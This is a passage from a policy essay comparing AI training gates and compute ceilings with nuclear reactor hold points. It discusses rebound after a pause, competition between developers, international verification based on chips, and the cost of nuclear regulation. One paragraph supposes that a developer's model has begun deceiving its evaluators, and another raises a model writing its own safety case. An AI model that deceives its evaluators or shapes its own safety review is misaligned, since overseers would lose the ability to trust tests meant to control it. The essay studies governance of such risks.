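Other scholars object to nuclear comparisons in general. Their main arguments, according to Hatz, are that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology while AI has uses throughout the economy, that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead AI development, and that experts disagree about the risks. Several of these objections are aimed at weapons treaties or an "IAEA for AI", and have less force against a comparison with power plants, which, like AI, are commercial, useful and in many countries privately owned. Writers on domestic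 safety regulation are more optimistic about learning from nuclear power. One recommendation in that literature is that developers should have to show that certain risks are below thresholds fixed in advance.

The disagreement about risk remains a serious problem, though. Everyone agrees that a reactor meltdown would be bad, so people argue mainly about how likely one is. People who disagree about whether a more capable AI model is dangerous at all will also disagree about what a gate should test.

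### What a developer loses by waiting

When a reactor is held at a plateau, its owner loses sales. The wait doesn't allow a competitor to build a better reactor, and the owner can start selling electricity again the day the hold ends. Reactor operators also have a reason to help each other, because an accident at one plant can shut down the others, as Fukushima did across Japan.

An AI developer that waits may lose its lead. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and each of three gates takes two months. A rival with no gates would catch up by the end of the third. The gates would delay the more cautious developer without delaying the most capable model by much.

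This worry also affects policy between countries. The risk analysis firm RANE (2026) warned that American limits on releasing and exporting frontier models could slow US innovation and help Chinese rivals sell theirs. The free-market think tank AEI argues that licensing would also protect established companies from newcomers, and that standards should come from practitioners' experience instead.

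Licensing could have that effect if compliance were expensive. A ceiling on training compute would probably do the opposite, because it would hold back only the companies that had reached it while the others kept training and caught up. That would be better for competition, but it would leave more developers close together at the frontier, and rivals have the strongest reasons to cut corners when they are closely matched.

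### Does progress rebound after a pause?

Another objection is that chips and better training methods accumulate during a pause, so when it ends, developers make in one jump the gains they would otherwise have made gradually. People call this stored potential an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that the jump occurs only if the restriction ends suddenly or developers evade it, and only if progress can catch up to where it would have been.

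Nobody knows how far it would catch up. In the simplest version of the argument, progress follows an underlying curve, and a developer returns to that curve as soon as it can train again. In the opposite version, it resumes at the old rate from where it stopped, so a two-year pause delays everything by two years. The truth is probably in between. If compute had been growing fourfold a year, a developer that regained a fraction f of the lost growth after a pause of t years could immediately multiply its largest run by

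J = 4^(ft)

| Share of lost growth regained | Immediate jump after a two-year pause |
|---|---|
| None | No jump |
| Half | 4 times |
| All | 16 times |

AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt a full rebound after a pause. Developers learn from each run, so a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if they had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. New models also bring in revenue, investment, talented staff and data, which help fund or improve the next model. A pause interrupts both the learning and the flow of these resources.

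Some of those reasons are weaker than they would once have been. AI models already do a growing share of AI research, and a halt on training would leave existing models running. Unless the halt also limited their use, developers could use them to find better training methods in the meantime. Developers would also keep earning money from them.

Two objections to pausing training are that a developer's progress will rebound dangerously when it resumes and that the developer will lose its lead. They partly conflict. If the developer can jump to where it would have been without the pause, the jump is dangerous, but waiting alone won't reduce its lead much in the long run. If it can't, it avoids the dangerous jump but never recovers the lost time. Making both objections at full strength therefore requires inconsistent assumptions about how progress works. Both can still have some force, particularly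 if a rival could do something irreversible with a temporary lead.

A stepped resumption addresses the rebound by lifting the restriction gradually. If a two-year pause could lead to a 16-fold jump, a ceiling that doubled at each gate would divide that jump into four steps. AI Impacts prefers safety evaluations of training runs, or perhaps a gradually rising ceiling, to a ceiling that ends all at once. It also says that time is most valuable close to dangerous capabilities, when researchers have more powerful models to study and better understand what they are dealing with. This supports going slowly at the top of the range, as reactor operators do.

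Under a ceiling, however, developers would still have the idle chips and better methods to train a much larger model at once, and every developer and government would know it. AI Impacts lists several ways a ceiling could disappear: the law expires, a court strikes it down, the government changes its mind, or a rival country's success causes alarm. A reactor held at 25 percent power has no comparable problem, because its unused power doesn't grow during the hold.

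### What an international gate would need

If the rival is in another country, a national gate can't remove the disadvantage of waiting. Both countries would have to accept the same ceiling, and each would need a way to check that the other was keeping to it.

Many of the scholars Hatz reviews think such checks would be difficult because AI is software and changes quickly. One of them, Baker, studied nuclear arms control and concludes that the checks could be manageable, though, if inspectors concentrated on chips and worked out their methods in advance. Advanced chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. But they are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and controlling them would not contain a model whose parameters have already been released.

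Inspectors would have to learn whether a model had passed its tests without learning how to build it. American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety faced a similar problem. Ding's study of that cooperation, also covered in Hatz's review, found that sharing complex safety technology required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

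The terms would also have to look fair to the country that was behind. The American Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They think the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. A shared compute ceiling would avoid locking in the leading country's advantage, because the country behind could catch up by reaching the same ceiling. But the leading country would be giving up more and might refuse for that reason.

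The agreement would also have to cover what happens when one country's model passes a gate and the other's fails. If the first country may continue, the second falls behind and has a strong reason to approve its next model regardless of the test results. If both must wait, neither falls behind, but one careless developer can delay everyone, and the country whose model passed may stop believing that the other's failures are genuine. Reactors offer no precedent, since a failed test at one unit normally doesn't affect the schedule of a neighbouring unit.

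Having all developers wait together seems safer while there are few of them and the cause of a failure is unclear. If one developer's model has started deceiving its evaluators, the other developer's model may be doing the same, with a test less able to detect it. Once the investigation finds a cause that clearly doesn't affect the other developer, the authority could let that developer continue.

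### Did caution make nuclear power too expensive?

Even a well-designed gate needs lasting political support. Nuclear regulation is a useful test, because many people now think it has been too strict.

President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 argues that the NRC has tried to protect Americans from the most remote risks without properly considering the harm this does to the economy and the country's position in the world. It says that only two of the reactors the NRC has authorized since 1978 have entered commercial operation. It orders the agency to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. It also asks the NRC to reconsider the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation adds to the risk of cancer, and the related rule that companies must keep doses as low as reasonably achievable.

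Guerra and Khlaaf reply that nobody has a well-researched alternative to these principles. They also argue that the order reduces the NRC's independence, and that political pressure will distort its judgement of costs and benefits. They object to companies using language models to draft licensing documents, because licensing is partly meant to make people reason about why a plant is safe. The same problem would be worse if an AI developer let a model write its own safety case.

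Both sides argue mainly about the rules for designing, licensing and building reactors. Start-up holds account for very little of the time or money, as the first new Vogtle reactor shows.

| Stage of Vogtle 3 | Dates | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| NRC review of the licence application | March 2008 to February 2012 | Nearly 4 years |
| First concrete to fuel loading | March 2013 to October 2022 | About 9 years and 7 months |
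| Fuel loading to commercial operation | October 2022 to July 2023 | About 9 and a half months |

The two new Vogtle reactors cost about 35 billion dollars together, against an original estimate of about 14 billion. Regulation contributed to the overrun, because Westinghouse had to redesign the reactor's outer building to withstand an aircraft impact years after the NRC had first certified the design. But Westinghouse also went bankrupt during construction, and workers had to redo a lot of faulty work, so the total doesn't measure how much the NRC added to the cost.

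Getting a reactor design approved is expensive, even before construction starts. NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, said it spent more than 500 million dollars and two million working hours preparing its first application.

The waits at regulatory hold points are tiny by comparison. At Darlington 4 they totalled 15 days. If a plant owner had borrowed 17.5 billion dollars, half the Vogtle total, at 7 percent interest, each day of delay just before commercial operation would cost about 3.4 million dollars in interest. A 15-day wait would cost about 50 million, or 0.3 percent of the amount borrowed, while a year's delay would cost about 1.2 billion. Someone could therefore believe that the NRC has badly overregulated reactor design and still want to keep every start-up hold point.

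Gates would take up a larger share of the schedule for AI training than they do for reactors. On 10,000 chips, the four runs from C to 8C would take about 177 days. If testing and review took 30 days at each of the three gates, they would account for about a third of the total time. Developers would therefore notice the gates much more than reactor owners do, and would press harder to shorten them.

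Some of that pressure is already affecting reactors. Guerra and Khlaaf attribute much of the push for faster nuclear licensing to AI companies, which want another 5 to 50 gigawatts of power by 2028. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop. Governments justify faster licensing partly by the race with other countries to build advanced AI. If governments can use that argument to loosen nuclear rules despite well-known reactor accidents, it would be at least as strong against a new AI authority that has no such accidents to point to.

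Deadlines are a reasonable response to slow regulators, but their effect depends on what happens when one passes. As *Certified Safe* recounts, the American drug law of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. If the agency did nothing, the company could sell it. In 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly abroad, had caused severe birth defects, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required the agency to approve a drug before it could be sold. An AI authority could promise an answer within 30 days, but if it missed the date, the ceiling should stay where it was.
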